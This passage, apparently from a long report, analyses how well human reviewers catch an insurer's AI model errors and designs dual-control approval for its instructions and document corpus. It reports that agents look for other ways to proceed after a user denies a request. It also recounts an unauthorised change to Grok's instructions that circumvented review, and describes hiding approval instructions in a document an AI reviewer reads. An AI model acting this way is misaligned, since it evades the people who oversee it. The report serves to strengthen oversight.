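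Part of that gap might exist because correct suggestions help. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without advice. The wrong advice therefore caused errors that people would have avoided on their own. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that adding the AI's explanation doesn't reliably help.

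Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10 per cent of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. As the share of cancerous images rose, misses became less common and false alarms more common. People who rarely see a positive case need more evidence before they report one.

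Asking more people did not help in the 10 per cent condition, and majority votes of seven students missed more cancers than single students did. If each judge is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

and this is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one-half. At *p* = 0.489 it is 0.484. Errors in class B are five times rarer than the cancer cells were. It doesn't follow that the insurer's reviewers will miss even more, because a reply about cover can be compared with a policy document and a blurry cell can't. But if they judge replies by whether they look right, the same effect should be expected.

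Reviewers' attention also fades over a session, and a more accurate assistant may make this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as accuracy improves, the remaining errors become rarer and therefore easier to miss. It cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

Time pressure can produce a similar result even if nobody gets tired. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check a draft to minimise the total minutes spent, including time lost later to missed defects. Below a certain error rate, checking takes more time than it saves, so she stops. Above it, she lets defects through at exactly that rate, however good or bad the drafts are, because she spends longer checking worse drafts.

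Suppose this rate is 0.8 per cent in class B. Customers will then receive 16 wrong replies a day whether the assistant errs in 4 per cent of drafts or 2 per cent. The reviewers' sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as the assistant improves, even though they have not become careless. If reviewers think errors are half as common as they are, twice as many get through. The model assumes very calculating reviewers and at most one important defect per draft, but it still gives a good reason to measure sensitivity again after the assistant improves.

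Omissions are harder to see because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. Rates reported in the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed suggested that AI note-takers invented 1.47 per cent of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. If uncorrected, 44 per cent of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7 per cent of the omissions.

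In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to verify them. The experts caught 51 per cent of false positives, where the system asserted too much, and 40 per cent of false negatives, where it missed something. That gap is large enough to matter but not enormous. Overall, the experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct outputs. In the study by Biro and colleagues, participants caught the missing diagnosis of ketoacidosis only slightly less often than the other errors.

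The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings, which they could revise after seeing the system's. They changed 21 per cent of their ratings where the system was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right, so their doubts about an output had little effect on their final ratings. An insurer that asks reviewers whether a draft "looks reliable" could learn something about what they notice but very little about what they would send.

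### Approving an agent's actions

Agents that write software ask the user to approve or reject each step before they run a command or change a file, which happens far more often than a physician gets a drafted reply to review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. This rate is weak evidence of inattention, since attentive users would also approve 97 per cent if 3 per cent of the steps deserved rejection. A test with dangerous commands is much more informative. Hyrax, a software blog, relays that people caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts.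 An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, so an independent repetition would be welcome. The classifier's usefulness also depends on how many harmless commands it blocks. But the decline over a session is what the research on vigilance would lead one to expect. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read a few large decisions with more care than a long run of small ones. (It may also be that plans more often need changing.)

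Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Seventy per cent of the developers who knew of past security incidents or worrying practices often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for heavier use, which might lead developers both to hear of more incidents and to approve more.

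The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers who don't represent all developers, but reports of actual damage are consistent with its findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that file contains.

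A rejection may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for other ways to proceed after a user denies a request. This is another reason to enforce the insurer's approval step in ordinary program code.

### Green's objection

If review often fails, requiring it may cause harm as well as waste money. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they legitimise flawed systems. He contends that people can't perform the oversight the policies expect, yet the promise of oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with algorithms they ought to reject. It also shifts blame for the system's failures onto the front-line workers who were supposed to catch them.

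The insurer could make this mistake fairly easily. Without review, a class B reply does $8 of harm on average. Suppose the board would accept no more than $4, so it rejects the assistant. A manager then points out that a person will check every reply. At the assumed sensitivity of 0.6, the harm falls to $3.20 and the board agrees. If the reviewers actually catch one error in three, the harm is $5.33, and the board has approved a system that exceeds its $4 limit.

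One reply is that review can be measured and improved. Transcriptionists removed nine in ten serious errors, so reviewers do not always fail. Green's causal claim is also hard to establish, because doing so requires knowing which systems an agency would have rejected if nobody had promised oversight.

But the reply works only for organisations that measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. His critics could agree with him on this. The board should see a measured sensitivity before it approves the launch, and it should ask whether the assistant would still be acceptable if the true sensitivity were at the lower end of the margin of error.

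### Tests of remedies

A seeded error is a known mistake that the organisation places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. If reviewers actually catch about 60% of errors, the insurer needs 93 seeded errors to measure that rate to within ten percentage points. At 20 a day, that takes five working days and costs $40 a day in reviewers' time. Identifying weak reviewers takes longer, because measuring each of the 15 reviewers to the same precision would take about 70 days.

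The seeded errors have to resemble the assistant's own mistakes. If they are only wrong sums and misspelt names, reviewers will score well even if they miss outdated clauses. Many of the seeded drafts should therefore contain outdated policy wording, missing exclusions or correct answers to a slightly different question. The sending program must block every seeded draft, even if a reviewer approves it.

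Items with known answers can improve review as well as measure it. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, with 290 participants competing for small prizes. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on them. Of the other images, 20 per cent showed cancer cells. When 20 per cent of the known images also showed cancer cells, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the harmless cells. When half of the known images showed cancer cells, participants missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

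To copy this design, the insurer would add 990 known drafts a day, half of them wrong, to the 1,980 real ones. The extra reading would cost $1,980 and would pay for itself only if sensitivity rose by at least 12.5 percentage points, say from 0.6 to 0.725. Sensitivity would have to rise further to cover the additional false alarms. A short practice session with feedback at the start of each shift would be much cheaper, although the experiment didn't test that.

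Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers averaged nine people's answers and corrected the result using the known images. With feedback at 20 per cent, this lowered the miss rate to about 9 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for nine yes-or-no votes. But the insurer would spend more on nine reviews than they could save. They cost $18 for a class B reply, where the average harm is $8, and would cost $540 in class C to prevent at most $500 of harm.

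The best evidence for limiting reviewers' load is the drop from 17 to 5 per cent in the permission test. It is indirect, because a decline over a session doesn't prove that a cap would prevent it. Each of the insurer's 15 reviewers reads 132 drafts a day. Suppose sensitivity is 0.6 for the first 50 and 0.3 after that, which is a proportionally smaller decline than the one among the agent's users. The daily average is then 0.41. If the insurer trained 40 people to review about 50 drafts each and spend the rest of the day on other work, it would prevent about $2,950 more harm a day for the same number of review hours. Training the 25 extra people would cost money, but probably not $2,950 a day for long.

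Measuring workload only by the hours saved on drafting leaves out the mental effort of supervision. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The most common complaint was the effort of understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

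Showing sources beside claims should help, because people defer to a machine more when checking is hard. Developers who inspected the exact changes to a file were less likely to approve four risky kinds of action without close review, while those who consulted documentation were more likely to approve one of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither finding comes from an experiment that varied the display. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on the information in permission requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. Showing three retrieved pages beside every reply could have the same effect, so it seems better to show only the sentence that supports each claim, with its date and a link to the current document.

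Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the draft addresses automation bias more directly. The reviewer would read the customer's question and the policy, record "not covered, empty for over 30 days", and only then open the reply. A draft that promises cover would contradict her own note. The low revision rates in *EduPanel* suggest that people who have already formed a view tend to keep it, though they also kept it when correct outputs contradicted it. If this step adds a minute, which costs 67 cents, it pays for itself in class B when sensitivity rises by more than about eight percentage points. The insurer could test this by randomly assigning drafts to the two procedures and seeding both with the same errors.

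### Class B with measured sensitivities

Under the cost rule, if 2 per cent of drafts are wrong, full review of class B costs more than it saves when sensitivity is below 0.25. The table applies the sensitivities from other tasks to the insurer's figures. It leaves out false alarms, and it is not a forecast, because insurance clerks may catch a different share of errors than transcriptionists or programmers do.

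| Where the sensitivity comes from | Sensitivity | Wrong replies sent a day | Daily gain or loss from full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists correcting dictation | 0.91 | 3 | +$10,490 |
| The insurer's assumption | 0.60 | 16 | +$5,544 |
| Physicians signing dictated notes | 0.49 | 20 | +$3,770 |
| Experts verifying assessments of videos | 0.44 | 22 | +$3,010 |
| Physicians editing drafted replies | 0.33 | 26 | +$1,320 |
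| Break-even | 0.25 | 30 | $0 |
| Users approving an agent's commands | 0.14 | 34 | −$1,810 |

Physicians who miss two errors in three would still be worth paying for here, but only barely. At that sensitivity, the gain would vanish if the assistant's error rate fell from 2 to 1.5 per cent. False alarms would also reduce the gain. At the 10 per cent false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*, reviewers would stop 194 correct drafts a day, and the $3,010 gain in that row would disappear if each one cost about $15.50 in rework and delay.

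A manager who sees 99 hours of review a day will probably ask for faster reviews. If reviewers took two minutes instead of three, the work would fall to 66 hours a day and each review would cost $1.33. The break-even sensitivity would then fall to about 0.17, but that low threshold makes the faster review look safer than it is. If three-minute reviews catch 60 per cent of errors, switching to two minutes leaves the insurer better off only if reviewers still catch at least 52 per cent, and a test with 93 seeded drafts could not reliably distinguish 52 per cent from 60.

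## Dual control and the independence of the second person

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If each catches 60 per cent of errors, the two together would catch 84 per cent, provided that they don't tend to miss the same ones. Organisations also bring in a second person for a different reason, to stop a single employee from secretly changing what the assistant tells everyone.

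### Two keys, two jobs and two signatures

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of separation of privilege, which holds that, where feasible, a lock that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) quotes the reasoning. Once an organisation gives the keys to different people, programs or departments, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. At the insurer, the accident might be a clerk uploading last year's clause, the deception a criminal tricking an employee into revealing a password, and the breach of trust an employee rewriting the claims guidance to help a friend.

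Two people can both approve a change without reading it. The control for system changes in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, is stricter. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, it requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change and makes both accountable for it. They must have the skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements an approved one. They can therefore rightly confirm that an uploaded file matches the wording the insurer approved, even if that wording is wrong.

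Several arrangements resemble dual control:

| Arrangement | What the people do | Can one person put a change live alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual control | Two authorised people each approve the same change | No |
| Maker-checker | One person prepares the change and another approves it | No, if software enforces the rule |
| Separation of duties | Different people hold different jobs in a process | Possibly, within their own job |
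| Ordinary peer review | A colleague reads the change and comments | Often |
| Two signatures on one form | Two people sign a record | Yes, unless the software checks the form |

Separation of duties divides the work so that nobody controls all of it. In NIST's version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions. The insurer could follow this rule and still let one employee publish a new clause alone, because every step of publishing may be part of her job.

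Maker-checker counts as dual control if the maker is authorised and her submission counts as one of the two approvals. Two people must then act before a change reaches the live assistant, but only the checker reviews someone else's work, and the maker has already missed any mistake left in her submission. The insurer therefore needs two people besides the author to get two reviews of a class C notice.

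Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is more specific about the checking, requiring two people to confirm a biometric match *separately*. Recital 73 allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic log entries can be a sufficient record of both verifications. But the article does not forbid the second person from seeing the first one's conclusion, and a log can contain two confirmations even if only one person studied the faces.

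### A dishonest colleague and an honest mistake

A dishonest author will pick the most careless approver she can, whereas somebody who makes an honest mistake doesn't choose who reviews it. Suppose nine of the insurer's ten approvers would each spot a harmful change 65 per cent of the time, and the tenth only 15 per cent. The change would pass 40 per cent of the time if the system assigned an approver at random, but 85 per cent of the time if the author chose the tenth.

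She can also try again after a rejection. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success and nobody tracks rejections, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78 per cent of the time. An honest author who resubmits a change has usually corrected it.

To stop a dishonest insider, the insurer should assign approvers at random, choose them from outside the author's line of management, and record every rejection. The approver must see every difference between the old and new versions, because a dishonest author may hide one harmful line in a long routine update. To catch honest mistakes, the insurer needs an approver who knows home insurance, has the source documents open, and has enough time to review the change.

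Expertise and independence can conflict when choosing the second person. An expert who sits beside the author is probably the best person to notice that 60 days in a proposed policy should be 30, but also the easiest for the author to persuade. Someone from the accounts department would be harder to persuade but might miss the error. Choosing at random from a pool of qualified people is a reasonable compromise. A small firm with only two home insurance experts can't do this, so it might ask them to check the content and have an outsider confirm who proposed the change and what it alters.

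### What a second check is worth

Let *m* be the share of errors that each checker misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Both miss an error with probability

*m² + ρ × m(1 − m)*

The term *m²* is the probability that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The other term, the covariance, is the probability added when an error that gets past one checker is more likely than average to get past the other. If each misses 40 per cent of errors, the formula becomes 0.16 + 0.24*ρ*.

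One review of a class C notice prevents $300 of the notice's $500 expected harm. An independent second review catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors and prevents another $120, and a third prevents $48. Each review costs $60, so the insurer should pay for two reviews but not three.

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Share of the remaining errors caught by the second check | Harm saved by the second check | Gain or loss after its $60 cost |
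|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% | $120 | +$60 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% | $60 | $0 |
| 0.83 | 36% | 10% | $20 | −$40 |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | $0 | −$60 |

The second check breaks even at a correlation of 0.5. On a day's 20 notices, an independent second checker gains the insurer $1,200, while one who catches only 10 per cent of the remaining errors loses it $800. In class B, even a fully independent second review would cost $2 per reply and save only $1.92.

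An **independent check** is a second check in which the checker works from the source material without seeing the first checker's result. This removes one cause of correlated misses, but others remain. Suppose half of all errors are easy and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and she catches 30 per cent. Her average is still 60 per cent. Two such reviewers who never communicate will both miss 1 per cent of the easy errors and 49 per cent of the hard ones. Together they miss 25 per cent of all errors, compared with 16 per cent if every error were equally hard to catch, so the second check saves $75 instead of $120.

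The insurer can catch more errors by pairing people with different strengths than by relying on independence alone. If one reviewer catches 90 per cent of wrong figures and 30 per cent of wrong statements about cover, and the other does the reverse, together they will miss only 7 per cent of each kind. The second check then saves $165. It seems better to pair an accountant with a policy specialist than to have two policy specialists work in separate rooms.

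All these figures leave out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of correct notices and either can block a notice, an independent pair will block 19 per cent of the correct ones. This may not matter much for a notice that can wait a day.

### Double-checking medicines

Much of the evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often verify a medicine before one of them gives it. In a *primed* check, which is not independent, one nurse tells the other something that can influence the check, such as the name of the expected drug.

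Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes her team's study of a children's hospital, where observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70 per cent of them. Nurses completed a second check for more than 93 per cent of the doses that needed one, but only 1 per cent got an independent check. Nearly all the other checks were primed.

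The primed checks brought no measurable benefit. The error rate was 72 per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 doses without a complete second check. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so many of these errors were presumably minor. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and conditions, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a modest benefit remains possible. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

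Where the policy left the choice to nurses, the doses they chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the doses they didn't. Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help. They may also have chosen to double-check at quieter moments, when errors were less likely anyway.

The hospital study couldn't establish whether independent checks work because they were so rare. Westbrook's team therefore planted errors in a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, who worked alone in one part and as independent pairs in another. The last column below is calculated from the results for nurses working alone.

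| Nurses | Errors found alone | Errors found by a pair | What a pair would find if their misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

Overall, the pairs found about a third of the errors that a nurse alone would have missed. At that rate, a second check of a class C notice would cost $60 and save $68. The benefit came from the experienced nurses, whose pairs did nearly as well as they would have if the two checks were independent. For the less experienced nurses, the difference between single and paired checking was not statistically significant. They found more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, so part of the shortfall seems to come from reduced effort.

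Westbrook, who helps to lead a programme to end mandatory double-checks, writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure appears to describe each nurse's own performance, because pairs together found more errors than single nurses did. Her stronger evidence for ending mandatory double-checks is a 2024 American study of a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase.

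Other studies don't settle whether a second check reduces errors. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses followed the rule. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checks are better than one. In a simulation reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs told to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs told to single-check. The double-checking pairs did clearly better, but most pairs in both groups still missed the errors.

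In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) found missed doses on 11 of 260 prescriptions with a recorded double-check and 27 of 192 without one. They describe this as a 30 per cent reduction, but the rate with double-checks was 30 per cent of the rate without them, so the reduction was 70 per cent. The double-checks may not have caused it, because a rushed shift could lead nurses to skip both the check and the dose.

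The insurer should therefore doubt a second check it has never tested, particularly if the only evidence for it is a high completion rate, but it should not conclude that second checks are useless. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms or the lack of a free colleague. An office can remove some of these obstacles more easily than a ward. Software can show the second reviewer the notice and its sources while hiding the first reviewer's marks, and a notice about next year's premiums can wait until the second reviewer is free.

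### Trying less hard because a colleague also checks

Psychologists call the loss of individual effort in shared work *social loafing*. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and teams did better than individuals.

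For the insurer, a 25 per cent loss would reduce each reviewer's sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.45. Two such reviewers would catch about 70 per cent of errors if their misses were independent. The pair would save $49 more per class C notice than one attentive reviewer, but the extra review would cost $60. The experiment also suggests an inexpensive remedy, measuring each reviewer with seeded errors and telling her the result.

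Hiding the earlier result may help too. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search simulated mammograms for rare targets, alone or as one of two inspectors. Cymek found no sign of social loafing when the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms.

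Teams found more than individuals in both experiments, so a check that isn't blind can still be useful. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable colleague, but not when they followed a less reliable one. This is a reason to hide the first reviewer's name as well as her marks.

People may notice over-reliance on a second checker more readily in others than in themselves. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. About 94 per cent were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their unit did it, yet 45 per cent agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. Thirty per cent said that some colleagues relied too much on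 the second person, while 15 per cent said this of themselves. Asking reviewers whether the second check works is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

For class C notices, the insurer could have each reviewer record the date, the premium and the customers affected from the source documents before she sees the other's entries. A program would then compare both sets of entries with the notice. The reviewers would discuss any disagreement afterwards, and the insurer would keep their original entries. This takes longer than signing below a colleague's name, and the insurer should include the extra time in the cost of the review.

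### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that somebody had modified the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised and violated its policies.

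xAI already had a review process for changes to these instructions, but according to the statement, whoever made the change circumvented it. The company promised to add measures to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. It also promised to publish the instructions on GitHub and set up a 24-hour team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Of these measures, only enforced review would have stopped the change from going live. Publication lets outsiders spot a strange instruction only if the published text matches the live text. Even then, the bot has already used the instruction by the time they spot it. The monitoring team could shorten an incident that starts at three in the morning. The account comes from xAI, which did not name the person responsible or explain how they bypassed the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the measures address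 what went wrong.

A few months earlier, in February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone. A required second approval would have given a colleague the chance to object in February and made it much harder for one person to act alone in May.

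### Making software enforce the rule

An organisation may enforce review in one place while the live assistant reads its instructions from another. The insurer's engineers might require two approvals in the system where they store program code, but keep the assistant's instructions in a database that any administrator can edit. The program that loads instructions and documents into the live assistant should therefore check the approvals itself. It could work as follows:

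1. The author submits the whole change, and the system calculates a hash of it.
2. The system assigns the approvers, and excludes the author if the rule requires two reviews besides hers.
3. Each approver signs in and approves that exact hash. Any later edit cancels both approvals.
4. Before loading the change, the program recalculates the hash and confirms that the approvals came from two different authorised people.
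5. It records the result in a log that neither the author nor the approvers can alter.

Two different user names aren't enough for the fourth step, because one employee might have both an ordinary account and a test account, or know a colleague's password. The insurer should link every account to one person in its staff records and require a physical security key for each approval, so that nobody can approve a change with only a stolen password or an unlocked computer. An AI agent working through the author's account should count as the author.

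Adding an approver, editing the loading program and switching off the two-approval rule should each need two approvals too, because an administrator who could do any of these alone could publish anything she liked. Somebody with full control of the servers may still find a way round the rule, so a separate program, which that person does not control, should regularly compare the live version with the latest approved one and alert several people if they differ.

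### Emergency changes

A second approver may be asleep when the assistant starts giving dangerous advice. Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces an older version of NIST's control, under which organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the current version, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, they need only consider the risk of requiring two approvals in such cases. The newer wording seems better, because a blanket exemption would give a dishonest employee an easy excuse for acting alone.

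If a new fault makes 1 per cent of class B replies wrong, it causes about $7,900 of harm a day, so waiting 12 hours for a second approver would cost nearly $4,000 if replies went out at an even rate.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem by letting one person make the assistant more cautious but requiring two to make it less cautious. An employee on duty could switch the assistant off, hold all its replies for review or return it to the previous approved version. She would need a second person to add a clause or release held replies. At worst, she could misuse her powers to interrupt the service, which may be costly but is visible and easy to reverse.

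Rollback needs a further limit because an approved version may be out of date. Returning to last year's corpus would restore the old clause on empty homes. One person acting alone should be able to roll back only to the previous version, and the system should warn her if that would restore a document the insurer has withdrawn.

Occasionally the only safe response is to publish new text, such as a replacement for an emergency number that has stopped working. One person could publish it alone for a few hours while the system alerts the other approvers. If nobody approves it in that time, the system should remove it and hold the affected replies. A person who took no part in the change should review it the next working day, even if the emergency is over. The insurer should also track how often this happens. If three changes in ten use the emergency route, staff probably find the ordinary route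 too slow, and the insurer should fix that before it disciplines anyone.

### Collusion and pressure

Dual control fails if both people agree to break the rules. Rotating approvers makes such an agreement harder, because an author who doesn't know who will approve her change has to recruit several colleagues, any of whom may report her. If only one of ten possible approvers is willing to help, random assignment sends the change to that person one time in ten.

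Approval logs can reveal suspicious pairs of authors and approvers. With random assignment among 14 colleagues, each should receive about 7 per cent of an author's changes. If one colleague approves 60 per cent of them, somebody has probably found a way to influence the assignment. Very fast approvals, such as 20 seconds for a 40-page document, are also worth checking, although the approver is more likely to be busy than corrupt.

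An honest approver may also give in to pressure. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. A claims clerk could similarly hesitate to question a change her manager wrote. The approver should not report to the author and should be able to reject a change without first discussing it with the author. Showing the author rejections without the approver's name may help, but the log must keep the name for investigators.

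### Whether an AI reviewer can be the second party

There is a reasonable case for letting an AI system provide the second approval. It would be available at any hour and would not get bored. In the test described earlier, an automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous agent commands, while people caught about 14 per cent. An organisation that mainly wants to catch mistakes might do better with one person and a good AI reviewer than with two tired people.

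A formal requirement for two people, such as the one in the EU AI Act or in NIST's control for system changes, rules out using an AI system as the second person. Accountability is part of what deters a dishonest insider, and an AI system can't lose its job or answer to a court.

Control over the AI reviewer matters even more. If the author of a change can edit the reviewer's instructions, choose its model or rerun it until it approves, she controls both approvals. She might also hide instructions to approve the change in a document the reviewer reads. A dishonest author faces a real obstacle if another team controls the reviewer and its settings, but that team is then the second party, and it has approved only a general procedure, not the particular change.

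For honest mistakes, the value of an AI reviewer again depends on how closely its errors correlate with the author's. If the author drafted the notice with a language model and the same model reviews it, the model may misread a clause the same way both times. The insurer can test this by seeding notices with errors that people have missed and counting how many the AI catches. An AI check that cost $1 and caught 20 per cent of the errors left after one human review would save $40 per class C notice, so it would be worth buying, but it wouldn't count as a second approval.

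The human reviewer might also try less hard. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that they believed a robot had already inspected, with its findings marked. The marks were nearly always right, but late in the experiment they left out five defects. Students who received marked boards found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, so the students with marked boards seem to have paid less attention to what they uncovered.

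If the insurer's reviewers lost the same proportion of their sensitivity, it would fall from 0.6 to about 0.47. The AI would then have to catch roughly a quarter of all errors, independently of the reviewer, to make up for the loss. The insurer could avoid some of this loss by showing the AI's findings only after the reviewer has recorded her decision.

For policy changes, the safest arrangement is to let the AI reviewer object but not approve. Two people must approve every change, even when the AI finds no problem. If it objects, both approvers must read the objection and answer it in writing before the change takes effect. If an AI agent proposes a change and one employee accepts it, the change still needs a second person's approval.

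## Dual control over what enters the corpus

A wrong reply misleads one customer, but the assistant can retrieve a wrong passage for thousands of questions. If 200 questions a day depend on one figure in the home policy and somebody publishes the wrong figure, the assistant will give 6,000 wrong answers in a month, each with an accurate citation.

Reviewing individual replies gives little protection against this, because a reviewer who follows the citation will find the same wrong figure.

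The language model won't reliably correct the passage either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that two models followed supplied text that contradicted their training in 78 per cent of cases. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), on questions a model could answer correctly unaided, it gave a wrong answer for 20 per cent of wrong passages, rising to 70 per cent with a technique that favours the supplied text. The insurer should probably expect the worse end of that range, because a model is unlikely to have learned the insurer's excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) in training and so would have nothing to check the document against.

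### How a corpus goes wrong

The most obvious fault is false content, such as a typo or a summary by someone who misread the policy. Outdated versions are harder to spot because they used to be right. Retrieval programs usually rank passages by how similar they are to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a policy changes from 30 days to 60, both versions are almost equally similar to the question. The ranking therefore can't identify the version in force.

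Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested this with 100 questions about 34 software documents. An ordinary retrieval system answered 58 per cent of all the questions correctly, and 55 per cent of the 20 about the content of a particular version. Their version-tracking system answered 90 per cent correctly overall, including all 20 of those.

When a new version of a document is published, withdrawing the old one is safer than relying on a model to ignore it. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, found that outdated passages reduced performance by at least 20 per cent even when the system had also retrieved the current ones. They had dated the documents and told the models to prefer the newest information. Newer models may cope better than those tested.

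Two current documents can also contradict each other. If the policy allows a home to be empty for 30 days and a leaflet gives the limit as 60 days, an approver who reads only the leaflet may not notice the conflict. An accurate document can also have the wrong access rights, for example when customers can read a guide to investigating fraud.

Other errors arise when software splits documents into passages for retrieval. A cut in the wrong place can leave "we cover burst pipes" in one passage and the limit on empty homes in the next. If the assistant retrieves only the first passage, its reply will leave out the limit. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits official documents by article, so that no passage combines articles with different effective dates.

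Someone may also plant misleading text in a document, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) finds that language models often repeat such text.

### A publish, step by step

A publish under dual control could work like this:

1. The author submits the new text with its source, a named owner, the dates it applies, the people who may see it and the documents it replaces. She also lists the answers that should change.
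2. A program compares the proposed text and settings with the live version.
3. The program runs a fixed set of test questions on both versions and lists every answer that differs.
4. A subject expert checks the changes against the signed source document.
5. A second person, who hasn't seen the expert's verdict, checks the effects on answers. The publish goes ahead only if both approve it.
6. The new version answers a small share of questions, and later all of them. The previous version stays ready for rollback.

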